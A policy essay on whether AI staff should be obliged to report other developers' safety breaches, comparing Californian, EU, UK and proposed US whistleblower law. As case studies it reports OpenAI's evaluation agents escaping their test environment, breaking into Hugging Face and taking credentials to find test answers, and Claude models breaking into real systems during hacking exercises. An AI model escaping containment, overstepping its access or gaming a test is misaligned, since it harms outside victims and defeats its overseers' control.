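# Should AI developers' staff have to report safety breaches by other organisations?

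## How staff learn of another organisation's breach, and what a duty to report would require

AI developers work under a growing number of safety rules. Some are laws, and others are promises the companies have published about how they will test their models and what they will tell the public about the dangers. An employee who reports her own employer for breaking such a rule is a whistleblower, and a few recent laws give her some protection. It is less clear what should happen when she learns of a breach by a rival developer, a supplier, a customer, or an outside evaluator that developers hire to test their models. The law could require her to report it, or it could leave the choice to her and protect her if she does.

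An incident in July 2026 shows how staff can learn of another organisation's breach, and how incomplete their knowledge can be. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, made the incident public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Over a weekend, an autonomous AI agent system (software in which a language model plans and carries out actions without a person directing each step) had used a malicious dataset to get into the company's production systems, collected credentials, and moved through several internal clusters of machines. Hugging Face's staff used their own AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They reported the intrusion to law enforcement even though they did not know whose agents these were or which model powered them.

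Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. Its staff had been measuring the models' full hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

The two companies connected the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's research systems almost by accident. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to odd activity in their own research systems, but they did not link it to the intrusion. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two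 of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

So for at least four days, people at Hugging Face knew that something serious had happened but could not have said who was responsible. An intrusion is also not the same as safety non-compliance, which here means breaking a binding safety rule or a safety commitment that a developer has published. Nobody could have told from Hugging Face's logs whether OpenAI had broken either.

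### A duty, a permission, or no rule

Suppose a Hugging Face engineer had recognised the OpenAI server name in the logs several days earlier, and her managers preferred to keep quiet. Under a duty to report, meaning a rule that penalises a person for not reporting a breach she knows of or suspects, she would be at legal risk if she stayed silent. Under a protected permission, she could choose whether to report, and the law would protect her from retaliation (dismissal or other harm because of the report) if she did. With no rule at all, she could still call the police or a journalist, but she would have only her contract and the general law of confidentiality to go by, and neither was written for her situation.

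A workable duty to report must also protect staff who report from retaliation. Otherwise, they could be punished for doing what the law requires. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to also penalise staff who don't report.

No law or published proposal appears to require individual AI staff to report another developer's breach when they learn of it. Gantt, a law student at Harvard, compares California's SB 53, now in force, with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress. In his account, both protect people who choose to disclose, and neither penalises anyone for keeping quiet. Newer bills take a similar approach. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Senator Mark Warner introduced on the day of OpenAI's announcement, which would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents.

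### Why reporting another organisation is different

Someone who reports her own employer has usually seen the breach herself or can look it up, while an outsider has only part of the information. Even the two companies at the centre of the July intrusion gave accounts that did not match at first, as The Record noted at the time in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's technical report later showed that both were right, because the agents had used exposed credentials and malicious datasets together. An employee at either firm who reported in the first week would have given an incomplete account in good faith.

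The reporter may also work for a competitor, which makes her easy to disbelieve and may make her reluctant to report. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests and known dangers. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, criticised the company on X. He began by saying that he "didn't want to post on Grok safety since I work at a competitor", then called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", as Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless".

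Barak and Marks relied on evidence that anybody could check. xAI had published no system card for Grok 4, and Barak wrote that the model would give advice on chemical weapons. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Marks pointed to examples of the model searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects. xAI had also publicly committed, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to being transparent about its risk assessments. The two researchers raised these points in public, not with a regulator.

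xAI's critics had stronger evidence that the document was missing than that the tests were. Marks wrote that other developers at least did something to assess safety before release and recorded what they found, and that xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had run some tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, and outsiders had no way to check.

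xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, about five weeks after the criticism. The results in it were worth having: Grok 4 scored at least 60% on a test of practical virology on which human experts score 22%, and it contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of the questions in a test of lying under pressure. But xAI did not mention the criticism in the card or say when it had run the tests. The episode is weak evidence that public pressure works, and it leaves open which of Marks and Hendrycks was right about July.

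The accused company cannot dismiss someone it does not employ, but it can still retaliate by suing her. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI sued a former researcher personally, alleging that he had taken confidential material about Grok to bring to OpenAI. The suit did not concern a safety report, but it shows that a developer will sue an individual over information that might reach a rival, and a detailed safety report could contain such information. The accused company can also decline to hire the person who reported it, which would be hard to prove and, in a field with few leading employers, could considerably harm her career.

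Her own employer may not welcome a report either. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke in, and Hugging Face's chief executive said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he believed there had been no malicious intent. That may well be correct, but any employee who took the matter further would have been reporting a customer whom her chief executive had just publicly excused.

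### Routes to knowledge

Staff who have changed jobs know the most about another organisation, because they have seen first-hand how their old employer works. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, within a day of each other. Once someone makes such a move, her old employer counts as another organisation. Her knowledge of it goes out of date, however, and she may have to wait before starting the new job. Fortune (2025) described non-compete clauses at Google DeepMind that reportedly keep some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months.

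Former staff's public statements also tend to be broader than a report of a breach. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he criticised his old employer for favouring "shiny products" over safety. That was a judgement about priorities, which a regulator could not have matched to a particular broken rule.

A new hire's colleagues may hear more specific things in conversation. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), US judge Rita Lin dismissed a separate xAI suit against OpenAI in June 2026, reasoning that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft of trade secrets. The ruling protects the company that asks more than the person who answers, who may still owe her old employer confidentiality.

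When two organisations run tests together, staff at both see the same records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was published on 30 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that used the environment of Irregular, an outside evaluator. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

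Employees at either company could in principle have noticed the incidents and reported the other company. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody at either company had noticed them. Even with a duty to report, staff would have had nothing to report until someone read the transcripts in late July.

Some evaluators and contractors work for several developers at once, and their staff may see more of the industry's failures than anyone inside a single company. METR, a non-profit evaluator, worked with Redwood Research on an outside assessment of how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face intrusion. By the end of July, Anthropic was also in talks with METR about a review of its three incidents, with access to all the transcripts. Staff in these roles are well placed to recognise a breach, but they depend on developers for continued access.

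Suppliers see less of a breach. OpenAI's agents had escaped through Artifactory, JFrog's tool for storing software packages. OpenAI told JFrog about one flaw in the tool on 6 July, after agents had taken over an internal copy of it, and two days later agents began using a different flaw to reach the internet. A JFrog engineer who reads a notice of that kind learns that the product has a flaw, but may not learn that a customer's AI found it while getting around the restrictions placed on it.

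Modal, which rents out computing power, was in a similar position. The agents ran code inside a customer's container but did not compromise Modal's own platform, so its staff had little reason to look for a breach. Staff at a chip maker are even further removed from a developer's work. They know how many processors the developer has bought, which might help show whether it trains models large enough for a particular law to apply, but sales figures don't show how it tests or contains those models.

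Finally, victims have the strongest reason to report a breach but often know the least about who caused it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but could not identify the intruder. Claude broke into three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed, even though in the most serious case the model had got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

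### The five parts of a duty

A law requiring staff to report would have to settle five issues, and the cases above suggest that all five are substantive.

1. Whom it binds. A duty on the staff of AI developers would cover Barak and Marks. It would miss the engineers at Irregular, JFrog and Modal unless the law named evaluators and suppliers as well. It could also bind only people whose job is safety or security, who are more likely to understand what they are looking at.

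2. What triggers it. The law must say which breaches count and how sure a person has to be: certain, suspicious, or in possession of good grounds. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents began the activity that led to Hugging Face, OpenAI's own responders traced suspicious network traffic to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. If people with full access could misjudge what they saw, a low threshold would ask a lot of outsiders. Public facts are another difficulty. Every employee of every rival could see that Grok 4 had no system card, and without an exception for what is already public, each of them would have owed the same report.

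3. Who receives the report. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, Anthropic to the organisations that its models had broken into, and Barak and Marks to the public. A victim has to hear quickly, so that it can change its passwords. A regulator can demand documents that no outsider has. A duty needs a designated recipient, the body to which a report must go, and that body has to be able to do something with a fragment.

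4. What the reporter must keep secret. A duty may come with a ban on tipping off, which means telling a suspect or others about a report or investigation in a way likely to prejudice that investigation. This can protect evidence and the reporter. It could also have done damage in July 2026. On 20 July Hugging Face told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. In effect it told the suspect, and that conversation was how both companies came to understand what had happened. A strict ban might have made it an offence.

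5. What the penalty is. It might be a fine, a criminal conviction or a bar from certain work. Members of licensed professions can lose their licence for failing to report, but AI researchers do not need one, so a legislature would have to create a licence first or choose a different sanction. The size of the penalty also changes how people read the trigger. If the penalty is heavy and mere suspicion is enough, a cautious employee will report almost anything she hears about a competitor.

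## What the law protects today when the breach is another organisation's

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, test one of B's models together. An engineer at A finds in the shared records that B released the model without running several of the tests for dangerous capabilities that its published safety framework promised. No law requires her to tell anyone. If she does, her protection depends on where she works, whether B's promise was legally binding, and whom she tells. Her own employer is the most likely to punish her, since A may not want to lose a testing partner.

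### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It turns some of B's promises into legal duties and protects some people who report breaches of them.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, also took in more than $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if it does not. So if B is large enough, skipping the promised tests breaks Californian law. A smaller frontier developer has no duty to follow a framework. It must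 not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but a promise it made honestly and later dropped might not count as one.

The size test excludes most of the industry. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, counted two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI qualified as large. On that count, the engineer would have had a framework violation to report only if B was OpenAI. Other companies may have crossed the thresholds since.

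SB 53's whistleblower rules, in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, forbid a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports with reasonable cause to believe either that "the frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that "the frontier developer has violated" the chapter containing the duties on frameworks and incident reports. The rule opens with "a frontier developer", meaning the company that must not retaliate. On the ordinary reading, each later "the frontier developer" means that same company, so SB 53 protects the engineer if she reports A but not if she reports B.

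She could argue for a wider reading, because the act requires courts to interpret it liberally and B may also be a frontier developer. But a court would probably give weight to the drafters' wording. They wrote "a frontier developer's" in the definition of catastrophic risk, where they meant any such company, but used "the" in the list of what an employee may report.

Even for reports about A, few people qualify for protection. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that this could include everyone who works on information security, or only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. An engineer who runs joint safety tests probably qualifies, but a product engineer who happens to see the same records may not.

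The harm threshold is also high. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that a risk of hundreds might not either if the deaths came at different times and in different ways. An employee who knows only that a developer skipped its tests could rarely show a danger of that size, because the tests are how people would detect it.

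The second ground, a violation of the chapter, has no harm threshold, so a covered employee who finds that her own company has broken its framework can report it before anyone gets hurt. San Francisco Public Press, which investigated how legislators narrowed the bill, was therefore too pessimistic when it reported that employees get protection only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. Death or injury is part of the definition of most critical safety incidents, but SB 53 uses that definition to decide which staff are covered and which incidents companies must report.

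Contractors lost their protection under SB 53 late in the legislative process. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood on 2 September 2025, described protections for "employees and contractors" of large developers. Amendments dated 5 September removed contractors, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) listed this among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The committee did not mention outside evaluators separately, but LawAI concludes that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation.

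Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that developers had worried about their trade secrets and feared that if too many people were protected, some might take unfair advantage. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late amendments.

SB 53 also directs California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. A's engineer can use it, as can the staff of suppliers, evaluators and victims. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review reports from the public.

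The channel would not help the engineer much, because it accepts only reports of incidents, and skipped tests are not an incident. Most types of qualifying incident require a death, an injury, or harm already caused by a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July intrusion at Hugging Face would have qualified only under that exception, if at all. The channel also doesn't provide its own protection from retaliation.

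### California's general whistleblower law

The engineer's best protection in California is an older statute that covers every industry. Labor Code section 1102.5 (FindLaw's text, as of January 2025) forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes to be a violation of a state or federal law, or of a regulation at any level of government. Its wording does not limit whose violations she can report. Illinois's statute is narrower on this point, since it protects workers who report dangers arising from their own employer's activity, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

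SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 intact and confirms that staff outside the covered class can use it to report violations of SB 53. So if B breaks its framework, it violates SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects the engineer when she reports it.

California's courts have had to decide whether the older statute protects employees who report wrongdoing by someone other than their employer. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), an employee of a recycling company had told police that colleagues were inflating the recorded weight of recyclables to obtain fraudulent payments. The company argued that the law covered only reports of an employer's own illegal acts, citing a 2003 preamble in which the legislature referred to employees who believe "their employer is violating" the law.

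The court rejected the argument and held that the statute also protects reports of "unlawful activity by third parties such as contractors and employees". It noted that an employer may have a financial motive to suppress reports about contractors and employees that reflect badly on it. *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, the law firm Seyfarth's guide to Californian employment law, still cites the ruling for this point.

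In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian, D.D.S., Inc* (2015), the California Court of Appeal applied the statute to a report that had little to do with the employer's business. Rosa Lee Cardenas, a dental hygienist, told police that a co-worker might have stolen her wedding ring at work. Her employer dismissed her after officers visited the office, and the ring turned up there the next day. The court upheld an award of $117,768 under section 1102.5. It also held that judges need not examine a reporter's motives or ask whether the crime was "public" enough. The holding on motives would help the engineer, because B would almost certainly say she reported it to benefit a competitor.

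The closest parallel to her position involves a client. *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC* (Sanchez, 2022), a federal appeals court opinion, concerns Aaron Killgore, who worked for an environmental consultancy. The US Army Reserve had hired the firm to assess a helicopter landing site in Texas, and told its team to leave out more than a decade of earlier helicopter training there. Killgore told the Army's project leader that the omission would break federal environmental law. He also raised it with his supervisor, who told him to do what the client asked. The client then complained about him at a meeting with the consultancy, and his supervisor fired him that afternoon.

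The trial judge had decided most of the case for the employer without a trial. The appeals court reversed that decision except on one claim, which failed because Killgore had no evidence that he had refused to take part in illegal activity. It held that his reports to his supervisor and to the Army were both protected, and left a jury to decide whether they had contributed to his dismissal. It also rejected the argument that there could be no violation to report until someone signed the finished assessment. An engineer who learns that B is about to release a model without the promised tests could rely on the same reasoning.

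None of these rulings concerns a rival with no connection to the reporter's employer, and no Californian appeal court appears to have decided such a case. Cardenas reported a co-worker, McVeigh reported fellow employees, and Killgore was asked to help write the document he thought unlawful. B is at least A's partner in the test, and A has much the same motive for silence as Killgore's firm. The wording of the statute would also cover a report about an unconnected organisation, but a lawyer advising the reporter would have only the text and some helpful reasoning to rely on.

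The law protects the engineer only if she reports to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. B is none of these, so A could in principle punish her for asking B about the gap in the records. Killgore could complain directly to the client because the client was a government agency. The law also doesn't cover reports to journalists or independent evaluators.

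If she wants confidentiality, she can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review of the call. This contradicts LawAI's criticism that the official channels have no confidentiality requirement.

B's trade secrets could cause her more trouble. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, and records from a joint test may well contain some of B's. But LawAI explains that, since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She would be much safer sending the Attorney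 General a short confidential account than the full test records, and safer still if a lawyer sent it.

SB 53 may also limit what A and B can put in their testing agreement. A separate clause bars frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. The clause is not limited to the developer's own staff or violations. Read literally, it would mean that if B is a frontier developer, B could not sign a confidentiality agreement that stops A's safety engineer from reporting B to the state. That reading is untested, and the exception for trade secrets might narrow it.

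Section 1102.5 binds the reporter's employer, A, and people acting for it, so it would not stop B from ending the partnership or refusing to hire her. If she changes jobs, her new employer may not retaliate because she used her rights under the statute in her old job.

The statute still does not cover independent contractors. It protects an evaluator's employees, but only against retaliation by the evaluator. If B responded to a report by cutting off the evaluator's access to B's models, the employee who wrote the report would have no claim against B under section 1102.5.

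### European Union

Under Article 5(2) of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive (Directive 2019/1937), the information a person can report includes breaches in "another organisation with which the reporting person is or was in contact" through work. A joint test is clearly such a contact, so the engineer can report what she knows about B as well as A. She may report reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts at concealment.

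The definition requires contact through work, so it excludes people who know a company only from the outside. A researcher in Barak's or Marks's position, criticising a rival for visibly failing to publish a system card, would probably fall outside it. The Directive's preamble also excludes people who report unsubstantiated rumours, hearsay or information that is already fully public. Someone who moves from B to A could therefore be protected when reporting what she saw at B, but a new colleague who only heard about it from her might not be.

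The Directive covers breaches of particular areas of EU law, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks they pose. Many developers have signed a code of practice under which they write a framework and use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Act does not make every sentence of that framework binding, but if B signed the code, the skipped tests would be good evidence of a breach. To be protected, the engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers.

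She can send the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, months before the Directive's protection extended to the AI Act. The channel accepts anonymous reports, and officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Reporting to an EU body gives her the same protection as reporting to a national authority, and she does not have to tell A first.

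B may open its own internal channel to outsiders who deal with it through work, but the Directive does not require that. Public disclosure is a fallback, available, for example, when the authorities have not acted in time or when there is an imminent danger to the public.

The EU also gives her some protection against B. The Directive's ban on retaliation covers more than employers, and its examples include industry-wide blacklisting and the early cancellation of a contract for services. She is also not liable for breaking confidentiality if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Each country implements the Directive through its own laws, so the details vary. The Directive will mostly help people who work in the EU, which leaves out many of the leading American developers' staff.

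### United Kingdom

For a disclosure to qualify for protection under section 43B of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One is that "a person" has failed, or is likely to fail, to comply with a legal obligation. Another is a danger to the health or safety of any individual, which need not involve a breach of the law or threaten a minimum number of deaths.

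The person at fault need not be the employer, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal established in *Hibbins v Hesters Way Neighbourhood Project*, reported in 2009. Hibbins, who worked for a community project, had told the police about a man wanted for rape whom she had come across through her work. The tribunal held that section 43B does not limit whose wrongdoing a worker can disclose. The ruling goes further than the Californian cases, because the man was neither a colleague nor a contractor of the project.

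No British statute requires B to run the tests in its framework. But section 43B applies wherever a failure occurs and whichever country's law governs it. An engineer in London could therefore rely on B's breach of SB 53 or the EU's AI Act as a failure to comply with a legal obligation. If neither law binds B, she would have to show that she reasonably believed the untested model endangered someone.

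Sections 43C to 43H set out who she can tell, and the conditions get stricter the further the recipient is from the organisations involved. She can tell A. She can also tell B directly, because section 43C protects a disclosure to another organisation if she reasonably believes that the failure is mainly that organisation's own. The protection for telling B is the clearest difference from California, and it suits a case in which B may have run the tests but left the results out of the shared records. She can also tell a lawyer.

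The engineer would normally turn next to a prescribed person, a body on a government list to which workers can make protected disclosures. No entry on the list appears to cover AI safety as such. The list does include data protection, communications, and public health and safety connected with people's work, and the engineer's concern about the skipped tests would have to fall under one of these.

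The AI Security Institute, the government's centre for testing advanced models, has the relevant expertise but not that legal status, so a disclosure to the institute or to a journalist would fall under section 43G or 43H. Under section 43G she must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must usually have told her employer already or have good reason to fear doing so. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal must consider, among other things, whether it broke a duty of confidentiality that her employer owed to somebody else, and A would probably owe B such a duty under their testing agreement. Section 43H relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures.

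The Act protects her from dismissal or other harm by A, and from harm by A's other workers and agents. It also cancels any term in an agreement between her and A that would stop her from making a protected disclosure. That provision does not cover a confidentiality agreement she signed directly with B, because it applies only to agreements between a worker and her employer.

### The federal bill in the United States

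No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, but several cover particular industries or subjects. One of these, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, already protects some staff who report another organisation. It covers employees who report shareholder fraud at publicly traded companies, and the Supreme Court has held that it also covers employees of those companies' contractors. An evaluator's employee might be able to use it if B were publicly traded and had misled investors about its testing, but most safety breaches have no connection to shareholder fraud.

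The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the gap. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analyse the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports it. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any violation of federal law "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use" of AI. Like section 1102.5, that phrase does not require the violation to be the employer's. The bill would protect reports to the Attorney General, a regulator or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress, as well as reports to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the misconduct.

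B's framework gets its legal force from SB 53, which is a California law, and Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill does not cover violations of state law. The engineer could therefore be protected under section 1102.5 for reporting the skipped tests, but not under the federal bill.

The engineer would have two other options. The first covers a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill does not make clear whose failure counts. Gitau and colleagues assume that it is the employer's, and warn that a company could use almost any response as a defence. If courts agreed with them, she would have to show a failing at A, even though the danger came from B. Even if courts read the bill more widely, missing tests might not establish a danger specific enough to qualify.

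*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes the second option, which covers security weaknesses that could let foreign countries or others steal an AI company's model weights or algorithmic secrets. If the shared records showed that B had left its weights exposed, the engineer could report that without identifying any broken law, but this option would not help her report the missing tests.

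The bill would make contracts that waive its protections unenforceable, but it would still not protect an evaluator's staff against the developer whose model they were testing. Gitau and colleagues read the definition of "covered individual" as excluding these staff in relation to the developer, because their contract is with the evaluator. They recommend extending the definition to people who have access to a system under a written agreement.

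The bill has not become law, so it does not yet protect anyone. In September 2026, supporters tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block.

### How the laws compare

The last column of the table assumes that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both bind B, and that the engineer works where the law in question applies.

| Law | Whom it protects | Whose breach counts | Protected recipients | If the engineer reports B's skipped tests |
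|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, section 1107.1 | Frontier developers' employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | On the ordinary reading, only the employer's | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with authority to investigate | Probably no protection |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Anyone's on the wording; the cases involve co-workers, contractors and a client | Government and law enforcement agencies, managers, colleagues with authority to investigate | Probable protection against A; trade secrets are the main danger |
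| EU Directive 2019/1937 | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | The reporter's own organisation, or another that she deals with through work | Internal channels, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in limited cases | Protection against A and, to some extent, against B |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | Anyone's | Employer, the organisation at fault, lawyers, prescribed persons; others on stricter conditions | Protection against A if she tells A or B; harder if she tells the AI Security Institute or the press |
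| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Anyone's for federal-law violations; unclear for dangers | Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with authority to act | None today; if enacted, only if B also broke federal law or the case met the test for dangers |

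## The case for obliging individual staff to report

All of these laws allow the engineer at A to stay silent about B's skipped tests. The case for a duty to report starts from the worry that she will, because she risks a lot by speaking up and nothing by staying silent. Nobody appears to have published this case in full for AI staff. Its arguments come mainly from the legal and engineering professions, whose members already have to report one another, and partly from people who want AI engineering to become a profession too.

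### What a duty would add to a permission

Colleagues and competitors often see a breach before anyone else can. The State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as a reason for making lawyers report each other. Reporting is especially important where the victim is unlikely to discover the offence, according to the official comments on the American Bar Association's model reporting rule for states, reprinted in the State Bar's *Proposed Rule 8.3*. The organisations that did not notice Claude breaking in were victims of this kind.

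A protected permission would also let insiders speak, but a duty could add the reports that people would otherwise decide are not worth the trouble. The ABA notes in its comments that a violation that looks isolated may be part of a pattern that only an investigation can uncover. A's engineer may notice one set of missing tests and put it down to bad record-keeping. An evaluator's employee may have seen another set go missing the year before. Neither would risk her career over what she knows, but a regulator with both reports would have reason to look at B.

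A duty to report would also help staff answer suspicion about their motives. Boaz Barak hesitated to criticise xAI because he worked for a competitor, and A's engineer would face the same suspicion. B would accuse her of reporting to help A, and A might accuse her of damaging a partnership. If the law penalised silence, she could tell both that she had to report.

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the related argument in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) that AI engineers should need a licence, partly because the risk of losing it would give them a good argument against a manager who wants to release a product too soon.

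The explanation can also have legal weight. BCS (2022), the British professional body for IT, forbids its members to disclose confidential information without permission from their employer or client, except "as required by Legislation". A statutory duty to report would meet that exception, but a whistleblowing statute that merely allows disclosure doesn't obviously do so.

A duty could also spread the risk of retaliation. Suppose five people at A see the shared records. If they are only permitted to report, each can hope that one of the others will, and if only one does, A will have a good idea whom to blame. If they are required to report, all five take a risk by staying silent, and A would find it harder to punish five people than one. This works only if staff expect the authorities to find out who knew. Investigators could learn that from access logs and messages once B's breach came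 to light some other way, but they would probably never find out about an engineer who heard of it over dinner.

The last argument is that a duty to report would make it harder for companies to cover for each other. B saved time by skipping the tests. A might keep quiet about this to preserve the partnership, or because A has skipped tests of its own and wants B to keep quiet in return. If staff are only permitted to report, such an understanding can last as long as none of them chooses to, but if they were required to, A's managers could no longer promise B their silence. In theory this is the strongest reason to require reporting rather than just permit it, but there is little sign so far that AI developers protect each other in this way. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic openly criticised xAI in 2025.

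### Proposals to make AI engineering a profession

Sharma, the American engineers' society and BCS all want professional status for at least some of the people who build AI, but they ask for much less when it comes to reporting others.

Sharma sets out the licensing proposal more fully in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, a 2025 law review article. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products and would have to follow technical and ethical standards written by their profession. Tribunals would discipline engineers whom their peers or the public accused of malpractice. In the earlier essay, Sharma gives the example of an engineer who fails to check training data for privacy violations or bias. Colleagues or members of the public "can" report that engineer to a professional board, which could impose anything from probation to the loss of the licence. Sharma does not describe a penalty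 for a colleague who noticed the failure and didn't report it.

The National Society of Professional Engineers says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of an engineering licence. Its statement on AI does not mention reporting others, but American engineering licences usually come with a duty to do so, so AI staff with a licence would probably have that duty too.

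The national council of engineering and surveying examiners (NCEES) drafts *Model Rules* (2023) for state licensing boards. Under these rules, an engineer who has "knowledge or reason to believe that any person or firm has violated" the rules of engineering practice must report it to the board, and may also tell other legal authorities. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Standards of integrity* (2024) contain a similar rule, which covers "another person or firm". Of the professional duties considered here, this comes closest to requiring an engineer at one company to report another company.

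In practice, the engineers' duty to report is less strict than it looks. NSPE's ethics board considered the owner of an engineering firm who learned that a competitor was working for one of his former clients without the certificate required in his state. The board noted that most state licensing boards oblige engineers to report such violations, but it advised him to ask the competitor about it first and to consider a report only if the explanation did not satisfy him. It reasoned that an engineer has time to clear up what may be an oversight unless the public is in imminent danger.

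In an earlier case that the board cited, an engineer reviewing another firm's work under a confidentiality agreement found designs that might break safety codes. He too had to raise the matter with the other firm's engineer first and go to the authorities if that failed. The board treated the confidentiality agreement as secondary where the danger to the public was serious.

A's engineer is in much the same position as that reviewer. If she followed the board's advice, she would ask B about the missing results, and B might simply send them. But B might also use the warning to tidy up its records, a risk the board could reasonably ignore in a case about a missing certificate.

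BCS wants everyone in a high-stakes IT role, especially in AI, to be a registered professional. Its *Living with AI and emerging technologies* draws on a 2023 survey of 1,304 BCS members, 19% of whom said they had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year. Of those who described their employer's support, 41% said they had received none, and 13% of those without support reported threats of dismissal, disciplinary action or leaving their jobs. BCS concluded that technologists need "strong and supported routes for whistleblowing" when they feel they are being asked to act unethically. BCS is calling for protection, mostly for people who report their own employer.

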